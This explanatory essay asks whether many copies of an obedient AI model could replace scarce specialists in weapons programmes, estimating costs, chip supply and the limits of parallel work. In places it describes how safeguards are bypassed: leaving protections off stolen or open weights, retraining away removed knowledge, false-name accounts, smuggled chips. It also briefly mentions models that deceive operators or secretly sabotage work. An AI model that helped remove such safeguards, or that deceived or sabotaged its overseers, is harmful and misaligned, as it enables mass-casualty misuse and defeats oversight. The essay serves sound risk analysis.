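# Could many copies of an obedient AI replace scarce experts in weapons programmes?

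## The argument that AI copies could stand in for weapons experts

A programme to build nuclear, biological or chemical weapons needs money, materials and equipment. It also needs people who have done difficult technical work before and know why it goes wrong. These specialists take many years to train. Most have lawful careers they would rather keep, and a government or group working in secret cannot advertise for them. The more ambitious cyber attacks also depend on scarce skills.

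Over the past few years AI developers and security analysts have asked whether large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, could make up for a shortage of weapons experts. One worry is that a model may become able to do a specialist's work. Another is that an operator can run thousands of copies of the same model, day and night, whereas a person can hold only one job at a time. If the model also does whatever its operator asks, money might fix a shortage that has held weapons programmes back. Analysts use the term *uplift* for how much more an actor achieves with AI than with the best means available without it.

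### What it means to copy a model

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. The developer produces them through training, a long and expensive computation. Running the model means loading the file onto specialised chips, which calculate a response to input text. Each running session is an *instance*, or copy.

Running the model doesn't change its weights, so any number of instances can run from the same file if there are enough chips. Each instance has its own instructions and record of the work so far, and it shares nothing with the others unless software passes messages between them. Current instances with access to a computer can search the literature, write and run programs, and work on a task for hours.

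Human skill spreads much more slowly than an AI model's. An experienced engineer can teach, but each student needs years of practice. Once a model reaches that engineer's level at some task, every copy of it starts at that level.

### Obedience, refusal and independent aims

Researchers use the word *aligned* in several senses, some of which include good conduct towards the world at large. The argument about weapons experts requires a narrower sense, in which an aligned model reliably does what its operator intends. The danger then comes from the aims of the operator, meaning whoever runs the model and gives it instructions.

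Many discussions of AI catastrophe start instead with a model that acquires its own aims during training and pursues them against the wishes of the people in charge. The February 2026 *Risk Report* from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, separates this danger from the dangers of AI under human control when it describes what very fast automated research could do. Such research might upset the balance of power within and between nations if humans control it, or lead to catastrophes that AI systems start if the AI itself has dangerous goals.

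If researchers found a way to ensure that AI systems had no aims of their own, a weapons programme would benefit. Its managers would no longer have to fear that the software was deceiving them or secretly sabotaging the work, so they could give it longer tasks with less checking. Human staff are seldom that dependable, because they can resign, deliberately work slowly or talk to inspectors.

A model that refuses harmful requests is a different case, because its developer has trained it to do most of what operators want but to decline some things, including weapons work. Developers often add classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block dangerous output. These measures restrict what users can get from the model but don't remove its underlying ability. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that are the same underlying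 model with different safeguards. Fable, which has strong protections in biology and cybersecurity, is open to all users, while organisations must apply through a verification programme to get Mythos.

An actor that has the weights, because it trained the model, stole it or downloaded it after the developer published it, can leave such protections off. Anthropic has also removed some dangerous material from its training data, which is meant to limit what the model knows, not just what it agrees to answer. But Anthropic thought it plausible that a sophisticated actor with the weights could effectively undo the removal through further training.

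### A country of geniuses

The best-known version of the point about numbers comes from *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The essay defines "powerful AI" as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can use a computer as any remote worker can, and works on its own for days or weeks. It has no body, but it can direct people and laboratory equipment through a computer. The resources used to train it can run millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, subject to delays in the physical world. The copies can work on unrelated tasks or together, perhaps with some groups specially trained for particular jobs. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) explained the phrase to general readers as machines of Nobel calibre that build things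 "autonomously and perpetually".

Amodei then asks the reader to imagine such a country, with 50 million inhabitants, appearing somewhere in the world around 2027, and to think about it as the national security adviser of a major state would. The inhabitants could be anything from completely obedient to driven by motives that people would find alien. The adviser would have to ask whether they are hostile if they have aims of their own, and who directs them if they follow instructions, since they would then be "essentially a country of mercenaries". Amodei suggests that terrorists might use some of the inhabitants to destroy on a larger scale than they could alone, or that a dictator or rogue company might control the entire country and use it to dominate everyone else.

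In his section on destruction, Amodei argues that few people want to kill at random on a huge scale, few could release a plague, and fewer people than chance would predict fall into both groups. Someone with the discipline to earn a doctorate in molecular biology usually has a promising career and a lot to lose. The exceptions he names are Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001, and the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released sarin nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. A capable and compliant model would break the link between ability and character, because an angry loner could use it to do what now takes a virologist's skill. Amodei expects the help to resemble technical support, with the model guiding a person through a long process and dealing with problems over weeks or months.

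The objection Amodei takes most seriously is that the people most disposed to mass violence may never use such help. A biological weapon can infect the attacker and does not suit the military-style fantasies of many violent people, and most disturbed individuals lack the patience for months of work. He calls this "very flimsy protection" and points to terrorists who prepared for a long time.

The objection is even weaker against an organised programme, which has salaried staff and a plan that runs for years. Such programmes probably exist. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the US Intelligence Community judged in its 2026 threat assessment that several states likely maintain active offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. But a state programme already has some experts, so it may gain less from a model than a loner would. Amodei's misuse section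 focuses on individuals and small groups, and only briefly mentions that people with expertise might do more damage with AI help.

The thought experiment is weak evidence. Amodei asks the reader to imagine the 50 million, and he writes that nothing in the essay is meant "to communicate certainty or even likelihood". He also assumes that the inhabitants surpass every human expert, which is much of what a sceptic would dispute. The thought experiment does make clear that an obedient workforce can threaten other countries without rebelling. In discussing political repression, Amodei remarks that autocrats now depend on people to carry out their orders, that there are limits to how inhumane people are willing to be, and that an AI workforce would free the autocrat from those limits. The same reasoning applies to weapons laboratories.

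### Anthropic's picture of a weapons programme

Anthropic's February report describes a threat closer to a staffed programme. A moderately well-resourced group, such as a team with expert backing, tries to make new kinds of chemical or biological weapons, engineered to do more damage than anything yet seen, including natural pandemics. AI would play a part "somewhat analogous to that of a team of world-class human experts", helping to generate hypotheses, work out designs and improve them over successive rounds.

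For harm to occur, someone with ample resources would have to try to develop such a weapon, in breach of international agreements. The attempt would have to succeed, and the weapon would then have to be used, deliberately or by accident. Anthropic judged each step plausible but the whole sequence highly unlikely.

The two judgements are compatible because a sequence of steps can stay improbable even when AI multiplies its chance of success. With invented figures, if each of the three steps had one chance in ten, given the steps before it, the whole sequence would have one chance in a thousand. Abundant expert labour acts mainly on the middle step, and if it tripled that step's chance of success, the chance of the whole sequence would triple to three in a thousand. It might also make an attempt more likely, since a government has more reason to start a project that it expects to finish. Anthropic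 gave the threat priority because the damage could go far beyond that of COVID-19.

The company rated the risk from its models at the time as low, "but with substantial uncertainty". It admitted that it had not yet worked out in detail which kinds of AI help would matter most to such a programme, and that the threat is hard to link to any test of a model's abilities. Its description of the threat gives no figure for how much faster or more likely success would become.

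### Helping a novice and replacing a specialist

Anthropic separates this threat from a more familiar one, in which a model helps someone with modest training make an existing weapon. It has a threshold for each, labelled CB-1 and CB-2 for "chemical and biological". Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, took effect in July and contains the current wording.

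CB-1 covers a model that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use known types of chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The question is whether the model lets people succeed who would otherwise fail.

CB-2 covers a model that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing novel weapons, where the possible consequences are at least comparable to those of COVID-19. The policy spells out what substitution means. With the model, a well-resourced team could carry the project all the way from design to use, where it would otherwise have had to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Footnotes make the terms more exact:

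- The team might have millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from top international programmes.
- The "small number" of specialists might be in the hundreds.
- "Otherwise" might mean a world where the best AI models are those of 2023. With that baseline, help that people already get from newer models counts towards the threshold.

A model can greatly help a team without replacing anyone on it. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors, but still placed it below the CB-2 threshold, though it said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. Under the February version of the threshold, a model had only to be able to "significantly help" such actors. A team might read and analyse far faster with a model but still need a specialist to decide which of its ideas deserve a year of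 work.

In September Anthropic found that a later model, Mythos 5.1, also fell short of CB-2, though it had CB-1 capabilities. In November it judged that the newer Mythos 5.2 did not cross CB-2 either. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the November decision but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what score would have triggered the threshold. These decisions are therefore expert judgements made without a published cutoff score.

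CB-2 also leaves out quantity, since it concerns replacing one specialist, which a single instance might manage. Another threshold in Anthropic's policy is closer to the idea of a workforce. It covers models that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security, such as weapons development. For now, the company's evaluations for that threshold cover only AI research. Neither threshold settles whether a thousand instances could do the work of a thousand specialists in a weapons programme.

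### The argument in six premises

The case that copies of an obedient model could replace scarce weapons experts needs six things to be true.

1. Expertise is the bottleneck, meaning that a shortage of specialists, more than of anything else, sets the pace of the programme. The history of past weapons programmes bears on this most directly.
2. A model can do the expert's work. Controlled trials with and without AI help bear on it, as do specialists' ratings of what models produce.
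3. Copies are plentiful and cheap. This is a matter for calculation from prices and numbers of chips.
4. Their work adds up, so that many instances achieve far more than one. Experiments with teams of AI agents can test it.
5. Materials, laboratories and testing do not cancel the gain. The evidence comes from history again, and from simulation and the judgement of people who know such work.
6. A hostile actor can run the copies. Records of misuse bear on this, such as Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), which covers biological misuse and conventional weapons development.

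Each of these can be partly true, and the size of the effect depends on how true each one is. If a project takes ten years, with four spent waiting for specialists to solve problems and six spent building and testing, free and unlimited expertise would still leave six years of work, unless better planning also shortened the building and testing. That is a large gain, but much smaller than the number of AI copies would suggest. If waiting for specialists took only one of the ten years, even a perfect model would make little difference to the schedule, though it could still decide the outcome of a project that would otherwise have failed because it lacked one person.

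The premises about cheap copies and combined work matter less to a programme that lacks only one expert. A state laboratory that has buildings, staff and materials but no world-class designer needs just one instance that is good enough, and could run it on modest hardware. Having many copies matters more when a programme is short of many kinds of specialist at once or wants to pursue many designs side by side. It matters most for work done entirely on computers, including much of a cyber attack, because an instance can carry out the next step as well as propose it.

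## How many copies different actors could run, and at what cost

The number of copies an actor can run depends on how much computing power it owns or can rent. Developers sell that power by the *token*, the unit of text that models read and write. A token is about three quarters of an English word.

### From chips to working hours

The basic calculation is a division:

copies = available computing power ÷ computing power that one copy needs

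An actor can add copies until it runs out of either form of computing power, calculations per second or memory. Each copy needs both, because the chips do billions of calculations for every token it writes and hold its record of the work in memory while it runs.

A copy can work all 168 hours of the week, while a full-time employee works about 40, so in hours alone one copy matches 4.2 employees. It may also work faster or slower than a person:

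output in full-time workers = copies × (168 ÷ 40) × speed relative to a person

A thousand copies working at human speed would do as much as 4,200 employees, and at half that speed as much as 2,100. The speed has to include time spent on failed attempts and checking, or the estimate will be too high. If the model cannot do the task, its speed is zero, and extra copies add nothing.

A weapons programme has to find, recruit and vet each new human specialist, then teach them the project, but it needs only a spare chip and a command to start another copy of a model. The copy can read the project's files in minutes. It has no debts or relatives abroad to investigate, and it does not leave for another job with the programme's secrets.

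The programme still has to trust the model and whoever hosts it, and it makes that decision once for all the copies. A hidden flaw in the weights would be present in every copy, and an outside company hosting the model could keep a record of the whole project.

### The price of a thousand copies

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the November 2026 price of the company's strongest generally available model as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A copy writing 50 tokens a second without pause would produce 4.32 million tokens a day, which would cost about $173. A year of this output would cost about $63,000 for one copy and about $63 million for a thousand.

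The speed of 50 tokens a second is an assumption. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Debuts Another Opus* (2026) gives 52.8 for Claude Opus 5, a cheaper Anthropic model, but AnotherWrapper's *Claude Fable 5 Pricing* (2026), an unofficial price tracker, lists only 8.7 for Fable 5. A slower copy costs less per hour and gets less done, since the price per token stays the same. Anthropic also sells a fast mode, which runs up to 2.5 times as fast at twice the price per token. At 125 tokens a second in fast mode, the copy in this example would cost about $864 a day. An operator might pay that when each step of a job has to wait for the one before, because extra copies would not shorten the wait.

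Input adds to the cost. An *agent*, a model that works through a task in many steps using software tools, must process its instructions and its record of the work again at every turn. According to the chip maker NVIDIA, the main agent in a coding session processes about 3.5 million input tokens over its first 40 turns. Most of that text is unchanged from the previous turn, so the provider can store it in processed form, in a *cache*, and charge less for it. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache. NVIDIA reports that coding agents commonly get 95 to 98% of their input from the cache. At 95%, the input for those 40 turns would cost about $2 at Fable 5.2's prices, compared with $28 without a cache.

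The daily cost of input depends on how much the copy writes at each turn. If it writes 5,000 tokens a turn, input adds about $45 a day per copy, and a thousand copies cost about $79 million a year. If it writes only 1,000, input adds about $223 a day, more than the output costs, and a thousand copies cost about $144 million a year. Real agents also pause while programs run or search results come back, which lowers both the cost and the amount of work done.

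An hour of one copy's time costs roughly $9 to $16, including input. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, puts a software engineer's pay at $50 to $100 an hour. At those rates, a thousand engineers working 40 hours a week would cost $104 million to $208 million a year and supply less than a quarter of the hours of a thousand copies running nonstop. Leading weapons specialists probably cost more than software engineers. For a secret programme, though, the main attraction of the copies is that they would do work many specialists would refuse at any salary.

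### Why tokens are not yet experts

The comparison with pay assumes that an hour of a copy's time is worth an hour of a person's. Epoch AI has tried two ways of converting tokens into human work, with very different results.

Epoch assumes that people think at about 380 words a minute, which comes to around 240,000 tokens over an eight-hour day. By this measure, a copy that writes 4.32 million tokens a day does as much thinking as 18 people.

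The other uses software tasks from METR, an organisation that tests AI models on tasks that human programmers have also been timed doing. GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. At 50 tokens a second, the same copy would finish that task in between 33 minutes and five and a half hours. An eight-hour day of such work would need 800,000 to 8 million tokens, so a copy running 24 hours a day would do the daily work of between about half a programmer and five programmers.

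The highest of these answers is more than thirty times the lowest, even though all of them describe the same copy. Token counts also vary enormously with how a model works. Quartz (2026) reported that Stanford's Digital Economy Lab found agentic coding tasks use 1,000 times as many tokens as ordinary chat and reasoning about code, but this does not mean that agents get 1,000 times as much done.

An *expert-equivalent* is the amount of AI work that replaces one specialist working full time on a stated task. To count copies this way, someone has to show that they finish the task to the specialist's standard, then measure how many tokens they need. METR's tasks do this for some kinds of programming, but the number of tokens per expert-equivalent could be very different for replacing an engineer who works out why a test failed. Some specialists are also valuable for a few decisions a year, such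 as which design to abandon, and a model that gets those decisions wrong does not replace them, however much analysis it writes.

### How fast the price falls

The prices given so far are for a new model. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. For example, OpenAI's o3 model scored 75% on a set of doctoral-level science questions in early 2025 at an average cost of 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

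The price falls fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, at about 66% a quarter, and the decline slows to about 32% a quarter two years later. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. If the 13-fold rate applied to the $79 million example, the same thousand copies would cost about $6 million after one year and less than $500,000 after two.

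Roodman and Bye warn that test scores are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), a study of 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models, found a much slower decline. The price of a given model fell by about 10% a year. Adjusted for the rising quality of the models on sale, the price per token fell by about half each year. But the price of a completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, increased token use faster than the price per token fell.

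Even the adjusted figure is uncertain, because some test questions may have leaked into the models' training data. When Zhu left out the suspect tests, the estimated yearly decline changed by about two-thirds, while the ranking of the models stayed almost the same.

Roodman and Bye track the price of the cheapest model that reaches a fixed level of performance, whereas Zhu tracks prices across the whole market. A weapons programme that needs one kind of specialist, and has found a model good enough to do that job, fits Roodman and Bye's case and can expect its costs to drop quickly. A programme that always wants the newest model may save little, since newer models tend to use more tokens. List prices for the most capable models have also fallen more slowly than the cost of reaching a fixed score. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, a million tokens cost $10 as input and $50 as output.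 That was under half of what the company charged for its earlier Mythos Preview, and Fable 5.2 costs a fifth less than Fable 5.

### How many copies the world's chips could run

In 2025 Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy on the hardware it had then. It estimated that OpenAI was running its models on the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s, a widely used NVIDIA chip, which is enough for around 10²⁵ calculations a day. GPT-5 probably needed 100 to 600 billion calculations per token, so the hardware could produce roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. A separate calculation from ChatGPT's message traffic gave around 20 trillion, and Epoch settled on a middle figure of 19 trillion.

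Epoch then converted tokens into an equivalent number of workers. The conversion based on thinking speed gives 80 million, and the one based on METR's tasks gives 2.4 to 24 million. Epoch combined the two into a median of 7 million, with a 90% range from 400,000 to about 300 million. A cruder method, which divides OpenAI's computing power by an estimate of the human brain's, gives only about 100,000. These figures cover only tasks that models could already do.

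Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, later estimated how many agents the whole world's supply of AI chips could run. They used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory for 2025 to 2027, a scarce component that limits production of AI chips, to work out how many advanced chips manufacturers could make. They then multiplied that by the number of agents each chip could run at once. The result, as listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, is 33 to 171 million simultaneous copies of leading models. If they ran without pause, they would work as many hours as about 140 to 720 million full-time employees, compared with roughly 100 million knowledge workers in the United States.

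The number of copies an operator can run depends heavily on the model. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives October figures of 30 to 60 million copies for Claude Fable 5 and 1.9 billion for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model. An operator who can manage with the cheaper model could therefore run at least 30 times as many copies on the same chips.

The 50 million inhabitants Amodei imagines fall within the range for leading models, but running that many would take a large part of three years' chip production, which is more than any single company has. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. Li and Bye also note that slow data-centre construction could delay the chips' use, and that their comparison counts hours of work, not their quality.

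The *Compute Forecast* of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, treats the copies' speed separately from their number. It projects that a leading company will be running about a million copies of a superhuman model at the end of 2027, each at 50 times human thinking speed, on 6% of its computing power. In the formula, a million copies at 50 times human speed produce as much as 50 million at human speed. But the fast copies would finish a chain of dependent steps 50 times sooner, at least where the steps consist only of thinking. The forecast relies on large efficiency gains that had not yet happened when it was published. The formula also assumes that the work of separate copies adds up, which becomes less realistic as their number grows.

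Estimates like these quickly go out of date. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity to run agents grew almost twice as much as its raw computing power, which rose 2.6-fold.

A thousand copies of a leading model would need fewer than one in 30,000 of the chips in Li and Bye's estimate, so the world's chip supply does not stop a weapons programme from running that many. The programme would still have to pay for the chips and get access to a suitable model.

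### What an individual or a criminal group could run

The table shows how many copies of Fable 5.2 each of four invented yearly budgets would cover at the list price, including the cost of input. It considers only money, and assumes that the company would sell to the buyer and that the model would do the work.

| Actor | Invented yearly budget | Copies running without pause |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | $10,000 | One, for 25 to 46 days |
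| Criminal group | $5 million | 35 to 63 |
| Middle-sized state | $500 million | About 3,500 to 6,300 |
| State with its own frontier developer | $10 billion | About 69,000 to 126,000 |

An individual's easiest route to a leading model is a paid account. Running many copies is a normal feature of the product, and Anthropic advertises that Fable 5.2 can coordinate "hundreds or even more than a thousand subagents", which are other copies that handle parts of a task. The hypothetical budget of $10,000 would pay for a thousand copies for about an hour. A lone attacker may have little use for that many, since one copy that reliably answers questions for months would provide the kind of help Amodei worries about.

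Account safeguards limit an individual more than price does. Anthropic's safeguards flag many queries about biology and cybersecurity and automatically send them to less capable models. By default, Anthropic also keeps Fable users' data for 30 days to monitor for misuse. Some business customers are exempt while Anthropic prepares a system that monitors data on the customer's own storage.

An *open-weight* model, whose developer has published its weights, requires no account. The best open-weight models come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the leading closed ones. Once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer can't monitor their use of the model or take it back. But the largest open-weight models are too big for a home computer, so an individual has to use a smaller one or rent servers. An individual who somehow got stolen weights for a leading model would have the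 same problem.

A criminal group has more money and can divide its work among several people and accounts. It can rent servers to run an open-weight model, or try to open accounts with AI companies under false names. Each account gives a company another chance to notice linked customers or a suspicious pattern of requests, so larger operations are harder to hide. Rented servers also leave a payment trail, though the hosting company may see much less of the work than an AI company would.

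Unlike a terrorist group, criminals who make money from cyber attacks can use their income to run more copies. If each copy brings in more than it costs, their starting budget soon stops mattering. Their limits are then the number of worthwhile targets, the skill of the model and the risk of getting caught.

### What states could run

A middle-sized state with no leading AI company of its own could easily afford thousands of copies at list price. But if its weapons laboratory used a foreign company's model, it would send its plans to that company's servers, possibly in a hostile country. The obvious alternative is to run an open-weight model on the state's own chips, where nobody outside sees the work and no company can cut off access. The state also doesn't have to keep the model's safeguards.

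Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI suggest that a thousand copies would need roughly 110 H100-class chips. Nineteen trillion tokens a day from 480,000 such chips is about 40 million tokens per chip, enough for nine copies each writing 50 tokens a second. Agents keep long records in memory, and a small data centre may use its chips less efficiently than OpenAI does, so the real number could be several times higher, but it would still be small for a national project.

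Export controls, such as the American restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China, are a weak barrier to running a thousand copies. They matter much more to a state that wants to run millions of copies, or to train its own leading model, which takes far more chips than running a few copies of an existing one.

Smuggling weakens the controls further. Chinese trade data for the 15 months to June 2025 show $3.8 billion worth of servers arriving from Malaysia, at prices typical of AI servers, but Malaysia's own data show only $0.6 billion worth leaving for China. Stewart says the gap is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it. The $3.2 billion difference would have bought about 21,000 to 40,000 servers at the reported price of $80,000 to $150,000 each. China is far larger than the middle-sized state in this comparison, but a programme that needed a few hundred chips would have to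 smuggle only a tiny fraction as much.

A state's intelligence service could also try to steal the weights of a leading closed model. If it succeeded, the state would avoid both the delay of some months and the developer's monitoring. Weight security at AI companies matters more against states than against individuals, because a state has the spies to attempt the theft and the chips to run the stolen model.

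A state with its own frontier developer is in a much stronger position. Its government might get the newest models before their public release and without their safeguards, if the company agreed or the law compelled it. It could also draw on far more chips. *The Epoch Brief* for November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. If those shares also applied to Li and Bye's estimate, American chips could run roughly 24 to 123 million copies of leading models, and Chinese chips 3 to 17 million.

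No weapons programme would get all of that capacity. Private companies own most of the chips in the United States and need them for paying customers, and Epoch AI found that most AI computing power probably doesn't go to the leading AI developers. A government could buy or take over capacity, but for secret work it would also need data centres it trusted. One per cent of the low Chinese figure would still be about 30,000 copies, more than a programme could easily find work for.

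The developer's staff may be a more difficult limit for such a government, because they control the weights and know how to remove the safeguards. Some of them would have to help or at least keep quiet. A programme that turned to AI because weapons specialists would not work for it would therefore still depend on the consent of a few AI specialists.

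## Whether more copies means more expert work done

The formula for output in full-time workers multiplies the number of copies by their hours and speed, so a thousand copies count as a thousand times the work of one. This is accurate for independent jobs, such as translating a thousand documents, but it can overstate the output of a research project, where some steps have to wait for others, most attempts may fail, and someone has to find out which results are correct.

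### Steps that have to wait

Computer designers met this problem when they began to link processors together. In 1967 Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a job that they can share. Suppose a project would take one worker a year, and several workers could divide a fraction p of it among themselves. The remaining fraction, 1 − p, has to happen in sequence. With N workers, the shared part takes p/N of a year and the sequential part still takes 1 − p. The speedup S is the original year divided by the new total:

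S = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/N)

This is Amdahl's law. As N grows, p/N shrinks towards zero and S approaches 1 ÷ (1 − p), which it cannot exceed however many workers are added.

The *critical path* of a project is the chain of steps that must follow one another, and its length sets the project's shortest possible duration. If desk work makes up 40% of that path, as in the ten-year project with four years of waiting for specialists, adding copies can make the project at most 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.67, times as fast. Ten copies would already bring most of that gain.

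| Share of the work that copies can divide | Speedup with 10 copies | With 1,000 copies | With unlimited copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.56 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 50% | 1.82 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.26 | 9.91 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.17 | 91 | 100 |

Desk work rarely divides perfectly either. An engineer can't calculate the stresses on a part before someone has chosen its shape.

Amdahl's law also assumes that coordinating workers takes no time or effort. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) adjusts for this by multiplying the number of workers, N, by an efficiency E between 0 and 1. Ten copies working at half efficiency on a job that is 90% divisible would speed it up 3.6 times instead of 5.3. An operator could make up the loss with more copies if E stayed constant, but E may fall as the team grows, because ten workers form 45 possible pairs and 10,000 form about 50 million. *The Novelty Bottleneck*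 (2026) connects this to Brooks's law, a 1975 observation that when people are added to a late software project, the effort spent on communication rises with the square of the team's size.

The same paper gives a counterpoint from the computer scientist John Gustafson, who observed that people with more processors tend to take on bigger jobs instead of finishing the old ones sooner. A project with a fixed sequence of tests could use its extra copies to work on many designs at once. It would finish no earlier, but it might be more likely to produce a working design.

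### Many tries at one problem

Suppose one attempt at a problem succeeds with probability q. It fails with probability 1 − q, and if N attempts are independent, all of them fail with probability (1 − q)^N. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

1 − (1 − q)^N

If each try has a 1% chance of success, 100 tries give a 63% chance of at least one success, 300 give 95%, and 1,000 give more than 99.99%. This is the strongest argument for having many copies, since a model that nearly always fails could still solve the problem.

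But the operator also has to recognise a correct answer. Someone who can't, and picks one of the 300 at random, still has only a 1% chance of being right. An imperfect check helps only in part. If it passes every correct answer but also 5% of the wrong ones, about 18 of the 300 will pass, and only about three of those will be correct. The operator then needs a better check to sort those 18.

### Errors that copies share

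The formula for repeated attempts assumes that attempts are independent. Copies of one model have the same training, so they may all fail on the same problems. Suppose a model succeeds in 1% of attempts overall, with a 2% success rate on half the problems and 0% on the other half. After 300 attempts per problem, it will have solved almost all of the first half and none of the second, for a total of just under 50%, and adding more copies cannot raise the total above 50%.

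Some real tasks divide in roughly this way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 includes results on 70 computer tasks that scientists drew from their own research. Fable 5.1 succeeded in 52.6% of its attempts, but a given model solved two-thirds of the tasks either at least 80% of the time or at most 20% of the time. Twenty independent tries at a task with a 20% success rate would have a 99% chance of producing a solution, while extra tries at a task with a zero success rate would produce none. The published summary does not separate these two kinds of task, so extra copies could raise the score a lot or only a little.

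Shared errors do even more damage when the operator relies on the copies' collective opinion. Statisticians have a formula for how many independent sources N partly repetitive ones are worth:

effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between their errors, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). However large N is, the effective number cannot exceed 1 ÷ ρ.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured ρ on questions that ask for a rough numerical estimate. Two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, which makes 30 copies worth about 1.1 independent estimators. The answers scattered at random around a shared wrong value, and averaging removes only the scatter. Answers from different models had a correlation of 0.591, so by the same formula 30 different models would be worth about 1.7.

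These were small models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong. It also found stronger agreement between models from the same developer, which was not clear among the small models.

Voting among copies can still help when wrong answers vary widely and right ones match. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites an early experiment in which taking the most common of many answers raised a model's score on school mathematics by 17.9 percentage points. But in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

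At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. The difference between 98.4% and 84.3% suggests how much a reliable check could help, but it overstates what the models knew because the higher figure includes lucky guesses. With four options per question, at least one of 15 random guessers would be right about 99% of the time.

Letting copies discuss a question can make them more alike. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had teams of up to 30 agents answer alone, then read one another's answers and revise twice. On hard multiple-choice questions, 30 debating copies produced no more variety than one. On hard arithmetic problems, debate reduced the effective number of different answers from about six to 1.8. The copies got most of the gain that others had credited to debate by reconsidering their own answers. Of the changes tested,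 only mixing different models raised the limit on variety. Most of the models were small, but the result suggests that a thousand agreeing copies should not be treated as a thousand expert opinions. Human specialists share errors too, but they trained in different places and have seen different projects fail.

### The cost of checking an answer

The value of extra copies depends above all on how easily their work can be checked. A computer can check a mathematical proof written in a suitable formal language in minutes or hours, and it can run a program against a set of tests almost as soon as a copy has written it. In such work, thousands of poor attempts can be as good as one excellent attempt. Testing the design of a physical object means building it, which takes materials, equipment and time, so if copies produced thousands of designs, most would never be tested.

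A laboratory trying to make a better battery might be able to build and test ten designs a month. If one design in 100 works, it will need 100 tests on average, or ten months, to find one. A thousand copies of an AI could propose thousands of designs in a day, but if these were no better than before, the laboratory would still need ten months. If the copies instead helped it choose which designs to test, so that one in 20 worked, it would need 20 tests, or two months. The time saved comes from choosing better designs, and shared errors do the most harm when choosing, because every copy may favour the same bad design.

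Simulation is a cheaper substitute for some experiments. It lets copies try many designs, but the results are only as reliable as the simulation is accurate. A very large search also finds designs that score well because the simulation is wrong about them, just as the imperfect check passed 15 wrong answers in 300. More copies make this problem worse unless someone improves the simulation with real measurements.

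### Ten thousand agents on a mathematics problem

The largest published success of an agent team comes from mathematics, where results are easy to check. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could break down, with speeds growing without bound in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports a proof that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. A group of roughly 10,000 agents running at once found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. Translating the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step, took another 17 hours.

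If all 10,000 agents had run for the full 88 hours, they would have worked 880,000 hours, more than 400 years of full-time work for one person. The agents on this problem sent 2.7 million messages, far fewer than the 50 million possible pairs among them, so they needed much less communication than in the worst case. They wrote about 130 billion tokens. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, a weaker model. At that price, the tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million.

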